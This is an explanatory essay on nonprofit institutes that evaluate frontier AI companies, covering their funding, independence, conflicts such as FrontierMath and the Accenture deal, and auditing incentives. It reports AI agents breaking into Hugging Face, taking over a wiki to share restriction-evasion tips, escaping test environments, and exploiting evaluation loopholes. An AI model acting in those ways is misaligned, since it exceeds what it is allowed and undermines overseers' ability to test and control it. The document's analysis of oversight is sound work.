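# Public-interest AI research institutes and transparency as a way to manage AI risk

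## Frontier AI companies and the outside bodies that examine them

Public-interest AI research institutes are nonprofits that study the risks of the AI systems a few large companies build, and publish what they find. Among the best known are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Transluce, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Epoch AI and the AI Now Institute. METR, for example, tests models and investigates accidents involving them, while AI Now studies the power of the technology industry. All of them, however, work from outside the companies and see only part of what they want to judge.

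Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. At the end of 2026 the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also train large models. "Frontier" has no settled boundary. Staff of a California State Assembly committee use the word for advanced AI that can perform a broad range of functions, as opposed to narrower systems that make predictions from past records, for instance in hiring or criminal justice. The boundary can also be set by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed that regulators review compute thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace them with capability thresholds, because the compute that a dangerous model needs will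 probably fall.

### Tests, system cards and safety frameworks

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure ability in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology. Others check for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked the system to do, and a few examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. If the results show that a model knows a great deal about pathogens, the developer may make the public version refuse certain requests. If the model lies to its testers, the developer may disclose that or postpone the release.

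METR's early work shows the reasoning behind such a test. In March 2024 TIME described how METR's researchers checked whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, acquiring computing power and using it to run more copies. A model can fail just because it lacks a good prompt, so they looked for the prompts that drew out its best performance, gave it tools, and trained it further on component skills such as searching through large numbers of files. When the model still got nowhere near the goal, METR felt fairly confident that neither the released version nor a slightly stronger one would reach it. Failure in a hurried test is much weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found what the model can do.

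Beth Barnes, METR's founder, expected even then that her team would grow less sure of its verdicts as models improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that pre-release testing had become harder to do reliably. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Evaluations still have some value. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that results rarely reveal much beyond the settings of the test, but that there was now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

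The public learns about these tests mostly from system cards, which developers publish with their models to describe tests, risks and safeguards. The cards often give little detail on how testers reached a result, and Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall". Developers have also released models without a card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

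A safety framework is a developer's own written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Many frameworks use if-then rules, which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. METR prototyped an early version of this approach, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices into law, but most remain voluntary. Under a voluntary framework, the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

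### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the risk from an AI model arises before release, when only the developer's staff can test it, rather than anyone with an account. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during safety testing, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, concluded from this that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with the wrong aims will already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, part of the danger has already passed by the time an outsider first examines a model a week before launch.

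Companies also typically refuse to say in detail how they train their models or what data they use, according to Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* This secrecy matters for safety as well as for copyright disputes. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted in September that his company had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less serious. He attributed them partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. A training environment is a simulated task in which a model practises and earns rewards. Testers who saw only the finished model might have caught the bad behaviour, but they would have struggled to trace it to that cause.

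Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to share tips on evading restrictions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that OpenAI did not disclose the episode until researchers found it. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of cybersecurity test environments and into the real systems of other organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These incidents all affected computers belonging to others. An incident that stays inside a developer's own network leaves no evidence for outsiders to find, so they cannot estimate how many such incidents there are.

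Bodies that test models before release see somewhat more than the public does, but often only briefly. Testers told Axios that they sometimes got days where they used to get weeks, and often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but received four, NPR found. Under a standard that several evaluation bodies have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A reassuring result depends on a patient search for prompts and tools, and four days leave little time for it.

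### Why the developer's word is not enough

The company that knows most about a model's risks also gains from releasing it. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), citing the company's share-sale filing, reports that Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company can now calculate how much money a few weeks' delay for further tests would cost, and a rival may release first in that time. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks more acute.

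In their opening letter, the founders of Transluce justified the institute by arguing that companies cannot be the primary arbiters of their own systems' safety, because the role conflicts with their commercial priorities. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI, similarly said that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

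These arguments hold even if no one at a company lies. A developer can run honest tests and still choose which ones to run, when to stop and what to publish. Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's model cards and risk reports, which already run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) is right to emphasize that sentence in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, since a long disclosure can still be incomplete.

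Companies sometimes volunteer bad news about their own models. The first risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, including harmful actions that no user had directed. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators suggested to the Associated Press that companies' warnings about their own technology win them public favour and let them set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected in the same article that talk of human extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Her objection is relevant to outside investigations because a developer can influence what gets investigated without changing any test results.

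### From AI Now to the promises of 2026

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now, the oldest of the institutes covered here, in New York in November 2017 to study the social implications of AI. The institute's policy research has since concentrated on the power of large technology companies.

Testing for dangerous capabilities came later and began inside the industry. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations and partly because she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. She set up ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. In December 2023 ARC Evals became a separate organisation called METR. METR says it has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot assessments of risk.

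Transluce launched in October 2024, according to its *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*. Its founders wanted better, publicly available software that uses AI to examine the behaviour and inner workings of other AI systems. They planned to try it first on models whose internals anyone can download, let the public check the results, and only then take it to the frontier developers.

Brundage announced AVERI on 15 January 2026 to promote audits, in which an outside body checks a company's claims against a standard. He described it as a think tank with no interest in conducting audits itself. By August, however, AVERI had tested Google's Gemini model on questions that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

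Outside examination of frontier AI companies was a specialist concern until the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026. In August, two METR employees and a contractor worked on a report on how OpenAI's models had escaped, and METR said it took no payment for the work, CNBC (2026) reported. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who remained at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

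Days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of the month, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a one-page accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Some of the work has gone ahead. In October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic.

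### The size of the two sides

The field that would examine frontier AI companies is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, probably the most prominent, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. On those figures, Anthropic grew by about 200 people a month, more than four times METR's full-time staff.

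Inside the companies, too, only a minority of staff work on safety. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched public profiles for the Mint column and identified 373 people in full-time safety roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low, and Anthropic said it spreads safety work across all its key teams. All three declined to give their own figures, so this rough outside estimate is the best available.

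The companies also have far more money than the institutes, although the institutes are no longer poor by nonprofit standards. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. AVERI started with $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 has averaged about $120 million a day, so it takes in as much in about 14 hours as METR raised in those six months.

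An examiner can be smaller than the company it examines, and a team of three can produce a useful report on one incident. But small teams struggle when several developers release models every few weeks and each expects an assessment within days. More donations will help only to a limited extent. METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff, which went from 20 employees in early 2024 to at most 50 now. Few people have the mix of technical and governance expertise that AI auditing requires, as Kahn notes, and the companies that would be audited often hire those people away with lucrative offers.

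## What makes a research institute a public-interest one

A public-interest institute is a research body that is bound to serve the public, not owners or clients. It has to meet four conditions: a mission to serve the public, a legal form that forbids paying profits to owners, publication of results as a public good, and answerability to someone other than its clients. A stated mission is a poor guide to who serves the public, so a useful definition has to rest on features that outsiders can check. OpenAI's mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity, and its critics could adopt that mission unchanged.

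### The four conditions

Staff, donors and courts can hold an institute to a written mission. METR, for example, is committed to discovering and publishing evidence about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks follow and how well safeguards work. If such a mission were not required, a trade association could qualify as a public-interest institute by registering as a nonprofit and putting its reports online, even if it chose every topic to suit its members.

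The usual American legal form is the 501(c)(3) organisation, named after the section of the tax code on charities. The AI Now Institute and AVERI both have this status. A charity may charge fees, build up a surplus and pay high salaries, but it has no owners who could receive the surplus. If a for-profit assessor lost its biggest customer by publishing an embarrassing result, its owners could reasonably object to the lost income. A charity has no owners with a claim to that income, although its managers may still be reluctant to lose it.

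Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. A published safety test comes close to meeting this definition. If an assessor reports only to the developer, the model may become safer, but the public learns nothing from the test and cannot judge whether the developer acted on the results. The founders of Transluce applied the same reasoning to their software when they decided to make it public. However, giving results away brings in no sales revenue. When Transluce appealed for donations, it earned only about a fifth of its funding, and it told donors that their gifts would let it put the public first even when commercial incentives favored something else.

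An institute that answered only to its clients would have to please the companies it examines. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that publishes on AI safety, has this problem because its members are the developers. American charities answer to their boards and donors and file public tax returns. State attorneys general supervise them and can go to court over their assets.

Public officials rarely force a charity to change course, but *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes one case. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company received a $12.5 billion offer for its stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general asked a court to block the sale, a judge granted a temporary injunction, and the trust gave up the plan. The attorney general was worried about the town, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. But the trust's main beneficiary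 was a school for children from poor families, and the trustees had wanted to sell to protect the school's finances. An official who intervenes may therefore be defending a different part of the public from the one the charity serves.

### The economic case for the nonprofit form

The best-known economic argument for nonprofits comes from a 1980 article by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, which Hwang and Lund summarise. Markets work well when buyers can compare products, agree on terms and tell afterwards whether the seller kept to them. Buyers of nursing home care often cannot do this. The resident may be too frail to judge the care or complain about it, and the bill often goes to an insurer, which has less at stake. A profit-seeking home could therefore cut its staff, keep the savings and lose few customers. Hansmann called this situation contract failure. A nonprofit home has to put its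 earnings back into the service, so it has less reason to lower the quality of care, and its nonprofit status can give some reassurance to families who cannot check the care themselves.

AI evaluation has the same features. The public relies on safety tests it cannot repeat. Poor work is hardest to detect when the result is reassuring, because a hurried search and a thorough one can both find nothing. A for-profit evaluator could do the hurried search, save most of the cost of the thorough one, and sell the same conclusion.

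Hansmann's theory has drawn several kinds of criticism. Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) objects that it confuses donors with customers, and would apply the idea of contract failure only to donors. This narrower version fits METR, whose donors pay for evidence that other people will use and so have reason to want assurance that the money goes into research. It fits an assessor funded by developers' fees much less well, because the developer can see what it is buying and may even prefer a gentle test. The buyer and the beneficiary of such an assessment want different things, and a nonprofit that depends on the same fees has the same problem.

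*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. A manager who cannot keep the profit from poor work can still enjoy the leisure it allows. Dishonest providers can also adopt the nonprofit form at least as easily as honest ones, so buyers learn little from the form. Hwang and Lund object instead that nonprofit foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and own the furniture company IKEA, even though customers can easily judge beer or a bookcase, so something other than contract failure must sustain these structures. They suggest that a shared purpose partly substitutes for shareholders by giving managers a direction and employees a motive. Their theory concerns nonprofits that rely mainly on sales, and METR relies on donations, but the point about motive probably also applies to researchers who could earn far more at a developer.

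The nonprofit form is still worth requiring because it removes the pressure to earn a return for investors, but it cannot make researchers diligent. Publication protects better against superficial testing, as long as the institute publishes its methods along with its conclusion, because other researchers can then see how thorough the testing was.

### What the institutes produce

METR mainly produces findings. For most of its history it has measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from making small software edits to doing AI research without human help. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain them. Transluce does some testing too, but its characteristic product is software, which METR also uses.

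AVERI works on the standards auditors would use to judge a company. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage compares this with the work of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit set up after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect the firms that audit American companies. AVERI expects to do something similar for AI auditors, but without the board's formal powers. It also develops audit tools and runs pilot projects with companies to find out whether audits are technically and economically feasible.

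Epoch AI collects data on the progress of the whole field, such as how much computing power new models use and what it costs. AI Now and the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute study how AI and the companies behind it affect society. AI Now also looks for opportunities to change policy and works with a coalition to bring those changes about. Unlike these institutes, LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, mainly tries to design AI systems that are safe from the start. It could serve the public without examining any commercial models, by publishing a method that developers then adopted.

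What an institute produces also determines how much it needs from the companies. AI Now can publish a critical study of a developer that refuses to speak to it, and Epoch can estimate a good deal from public information. METR cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it in. AVERI can write an audit standard without anyone's permission, but the standard has no effect until a company accepts an audit or a government requires one.

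### Two meanings of the public interest

METR and AI Now both meet the four conditions, but they disagree about what the public most needs. METR is mainly concerned about a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI systems that are more capable than they are and pursue conflicting goals. METR observes that most people do not want this, but that it could still happen if decision-makers fail to see the danger or to coordinate. On this view, the companies have the same basic interest as everyone else but lack evidence and a way to act on it together. METR therefore writes for companies as well as for governments and the public, and runs many of its assessments in cooperation with developers.

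AI Now sees a conflict between the interests of AI companies and the public, while METR sees a shared interest. AI Now opposes commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in very few companies and the lack of public accountability, all of which companies can profit from. Its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, argues that nobody will be able to hold the industry accountable to the public without contending with the power of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Better measurements of what a model can do would not resolve that conflict. An AI system that an employer uses to watch its staff more closely could do exactly what its makers intended, show no dangerous ability in any test, and still be harmful in AI Now's sense.

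This disagreement affects what gets studied. Sarah Shoker complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers. Her complaint is about the choice of subject, which an institute can get wrong even if it does every test well. Those who worry about catastrophe can reply that a catastrophe would also hurt the people who suffer most from present harms, and that nobody could study it afterwards and do better next time. The strength of this reply depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which is one of the things METR is trying to find out.

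Some organisations try to cover both. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* programme, which funds work on AI oversight, lists human rights, equity, safety, security and accountability among its public-interest considerations. Transluce planned to study deception by models along with mental health and child safety. Brundage argues that people can agree on the need for audits without agreeing on whether AI is an ordinary technology or an exceptionally dangerous one. Similarly, a definition of public-interest institutes should require them to work for the public, but not to hold a particular view of which danger is worst.

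### Companies that do the same work

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named its first four embedded evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, while Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, are companies with investors. OpenAI published one set of protocols for all four, including rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Vals AI, also a company, publishes rankings of models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work.

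Goodfire and Vals AI don't meet the condition on legal form, whatever the quality of their work. A company can keep a promise to publish unwelcome results for years, but its owners are entitled to care about what this costs them, and they may change the policy or sell the company to someone who will. A strict contract can limit this problem for one assessment, and may matter more than the assessor's legal form to a reader who only wants to know whether that assessment is sound.

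Apollo Research began as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. In January 2026 it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. OpenAI (2025) explained when it chose the same form that such a company has to consider both its shareholders' interests and its mission. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change mainly to grow, because demand for its research and evaluations was rising quickly and it thought a nonprofit would find it hard to keep up. It bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price that an outside firm had assessed, raised money from investors, and set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents.

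To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. It plans to add a second when the board grows to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats either way, too few to win an ordinary vote alone. Outsiders may not be able to enforce the mission either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a public benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, while Delaware law gives its attorney general no such independent right.

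Apollo Research continues to publish, and in September 2026 it called for embedded evaluations with public reports. But it no longer meets the definition, because it now has owners and is offering its products first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, a group that overlaps with the developers it evaluates. Its argument about scale is still a serious one. The field is so small that an assessor that can grow fast may do more for the public than one with a purer legal form and a long waiting list.

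### A charity that controls a developer

The OpenAI Foundation has the right legal form, since it is a nonprofit, but it is a very different kind of body. It is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025, in which shares in OpenAI and rights to more shares account for nearly all of the $167 billion. The foundation also controls OpenAI, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

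The foundation is in some ways more answerable than METR or AI Now. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose and safety is given priority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and policy advocates, counts 20 concessions. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year, and its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security decisions. A committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information.

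These powers depend on people with divided duties. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreement, only two of the foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board. Christiano joined in September 2026. The safety committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, concludes that OpenAI's structure creates friction, but in response to the wrong events.

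The foundation would not be a research institute even if its board were fully independent. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that it is "not a research organization" but a grantmaking one. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that it promised $1 billion over the following year, mainly for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. These grants may do a great deal of good, but they do not replace published findings about OpenAI's models.

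The foundation also shows that the condition on legal form is incomplete. It has no owners, but nearly all its wealth is in one company, so it gains from that company's success much as any other shareholder does. An institute in that position could hardly judge neutrally whether the company should delay a profitable model.

OpenAI's history shows that a nonprofit may do little even when it controls an AI developer. After OpenAI set up its for-profit business in 2019, the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million, WTOP News found in its tax filings. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf warned that such filings are a poor measure of whether OpenAI was pursuing its charitable mission, since they do not show whether its products serve humanity. Anthropic has a similar structure, and Hwang and Lund class it as a "nonprofit enterprise" because a charitable trust controls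 it. If nonprofit control were enough to make an organization a public-interest institute, the definition would include two of the companies that such institutes exist to examine.

### Corporate members and government institutes

Partnership on AI is a 501(c)(3) organisation that technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions set up together. Its partners include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes the organisation's safeguards against corporate influence: the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, companies may not tie their main contributions to particular projects, and directors do not decide what a project concludes.

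The rules protect Partnership on AI's conclusions from company influence better than they protect its choice of research questions. The board guides and approves the overall research strategy, so directors from companies have a say in which subjects the organisation takes up. Companies also supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Its methods rely on cooperation too. For its work on AI-generated media, for example, it drew lessons from case studies submitted by 18 supporters of its own framework. This works well for learning how willing companies handle a problem, but poorly for catching unwilling ones. Partnership on AI meets the conditions on mission, legal form and publication, but it answers in large part to the companies whose conduct it studies. It is better understood as a meeting place for companies and their critics than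 as an institute like AI Now, even though AI Now is a member.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has no owners or clients and answers to ministers, and through them to Parliament. In that respect it has a stronger claim to act for the public than any charity, whose trustees nobody elected. But a government has its own interests, such as attracting AI investment, and it can redefine its institute's mission at will. Britain did so in 2025, when it changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for anyone who shares AI Now's view of the public interest, and the institute's researchers had no separate charter to appeal to. A government institute can meet all four conditions only as long as ministers want it to, which is a good reason to have nonprofit institutes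 as well.

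## Independence: money, staff, donors and legal pressure

An institute with a public mission and charitable status can still go easy on a company it is afraid to offend. It is independent if it can choose its questions, methods and published conclusions without the company it assesses being able to punish or reward it for those choices. Nobody can observe this independence directly, but outsiders can check most threats to it by asking who pays the institute, who supplies its computing credits, where its staff come from and go, who chooses what it assesses, and what the company can do after an unwelcome report.

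### What the institutes accept

METR, AVERI, AI Now and Epoch AI have set different rules about money. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports AVERI's rule in its summary of an interview with the founder, and Epoch AI gives its own rules in *Funders*.

| Institute | Money from AI companies | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Accepts free use of models; refuses donations from employees of frontier developers |
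| AVERI | No cash from frontier developers | Accepts credits for using their models |
| AI Now | No corporate money | Relies on philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | Accepts paid work, including from frontier developers | Discloses research sponsorship and agreements on access to data |

In a past appeal for funds, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Nearly half its budget could in principle have come from people who owned shares in the companies it assessed. Many of them would probably have given because they were worried about their employers, but readers of METR's reports could not have known that. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier developer makes or directs.

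METR can afford the stricter rule. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, about five times the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024, according to figures in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had sought about $15 million for 2026, split equally among three main lines of work. The commitments may cover several years, so the $71 million is not directly comparable with one year's income, but METR is clearly no longer short of money. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that promised about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for joint work (RAND, 2024). Governments also contribute. The UK AI Security Institute is among METR's supporters, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice.

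Epoch AI lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for investment firms and government bodies, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Before it accepts a project, it asks whether the results will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence over them. It charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients. FAR.AI, another nonprofit that works with frontier developers, gives the same reason for charging them in *We are committed to transparency*. This concern about subsidies is a reasonable objection to METR's policy, because donors who pay for a test that only the developer sees are giving money to a company that could easily have bought the test itself. The objection is much weaker when METR publishes the results, because the donors have paid for something the public can use.

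Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks would rise in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible financial planning, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a small stake in how investors judge that progress.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's best-known conflict of interest involved FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that it published in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark. It contained hundreds of new mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

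Until that day, Epoch had not told the public that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also owned the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was funding their work. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check the results.

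Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power per problem, and Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI had cheated. There is no evidence that OpenAI's money changed the difficulty of the problems or the marking. The harm was that people who read about the 25% score in December could not take into account that the company announcing it owned the test, and that contributors lost the chance to refuse to contribute.

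Epoch now lists the contract on its website, along with two further FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026. It has also evaluated a system from Google DeepMind on FrontierMath, a benchmark that Google DeepMind's competitor OpenAI paid for. Because the contract is public, Google DeepMind can at least know this and object. The conflict of interest remains after disclosure, but other people can decide how much to discount the result, and they can do that well only if the disclosure comes first.

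### Anthropic's payment to Accenture

When Anthropic hired an evaluator in 2026, it disclosed its payment from the start. On 18 September it announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than METR was raising even at its 2026 pace.

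Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluations addressed the potential conflict of interest.

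Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a report that made those businesses nervous about Claude would hurt Accenture's sales. This gives Accenture a reason to avoid such a report even without a threat from Anthropic, and it may be a bigger problem than the fee for the evaluations.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they didn't want frontier developers to own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that they opposed any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture plainly seems to fail the condition on other business.

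Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The urgency and the lack of a funding system are good reasons for Anthropic to pay someone, since the nonprofits are too small to do all the work, but they do not explain why the first evaluator had to be a major business partner. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own money.

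### Why a paying client gets a milder report

Even an honest auditor can favour the client who pays. Suppose an auditor finds a fault that a reasonable person could call either serious or minor. If the auditor calls it serious, the client may go elsewhere next year, and the auditor would lose the future fees. If the auditor calls it minor, the auditor suffers only if someone later exposes the mistake. The auditor therefore gains from the milder judgement whenever the chance of losing the client, multiplied by the value of the future fees, is greater than the chance of exposure multiplied by the damage it would do. The auditor may sincerely believe the milder judgement, because people easily believe what benefits them.

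Audit results can be biased even if every auditor is honest. Some auditors use stricter methods than others, and a company that chooses its own auditor can hire a lenient one. Over time, the strict auditors lose business.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees and serving as its auditor. They add that research on financial auditing finds a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the same worry about AI evaluators when he asked CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

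### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from audits of industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial of a different system, and published the results in 2013.

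The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the trial's 473 plants to the new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff checked the auditors' work by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

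Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The repeated measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. This reduction was modest compared with the differences between plants, but the regulator achieved it without lowering the limits or raising the fines. Gujarat later made random assignment of auditors a general rule.

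The trial changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the checks all at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed or whether central payment alone would have produced the whole effect. AI assessments are also harder to check. A second inspector can measure the same chimney in a few hours, but two competent teams can disagree for months about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. This makes repeat checks less effective for AI and leaves more room for judgement that a fee can influence, so the bias may well be worse.

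### Other ways to pay

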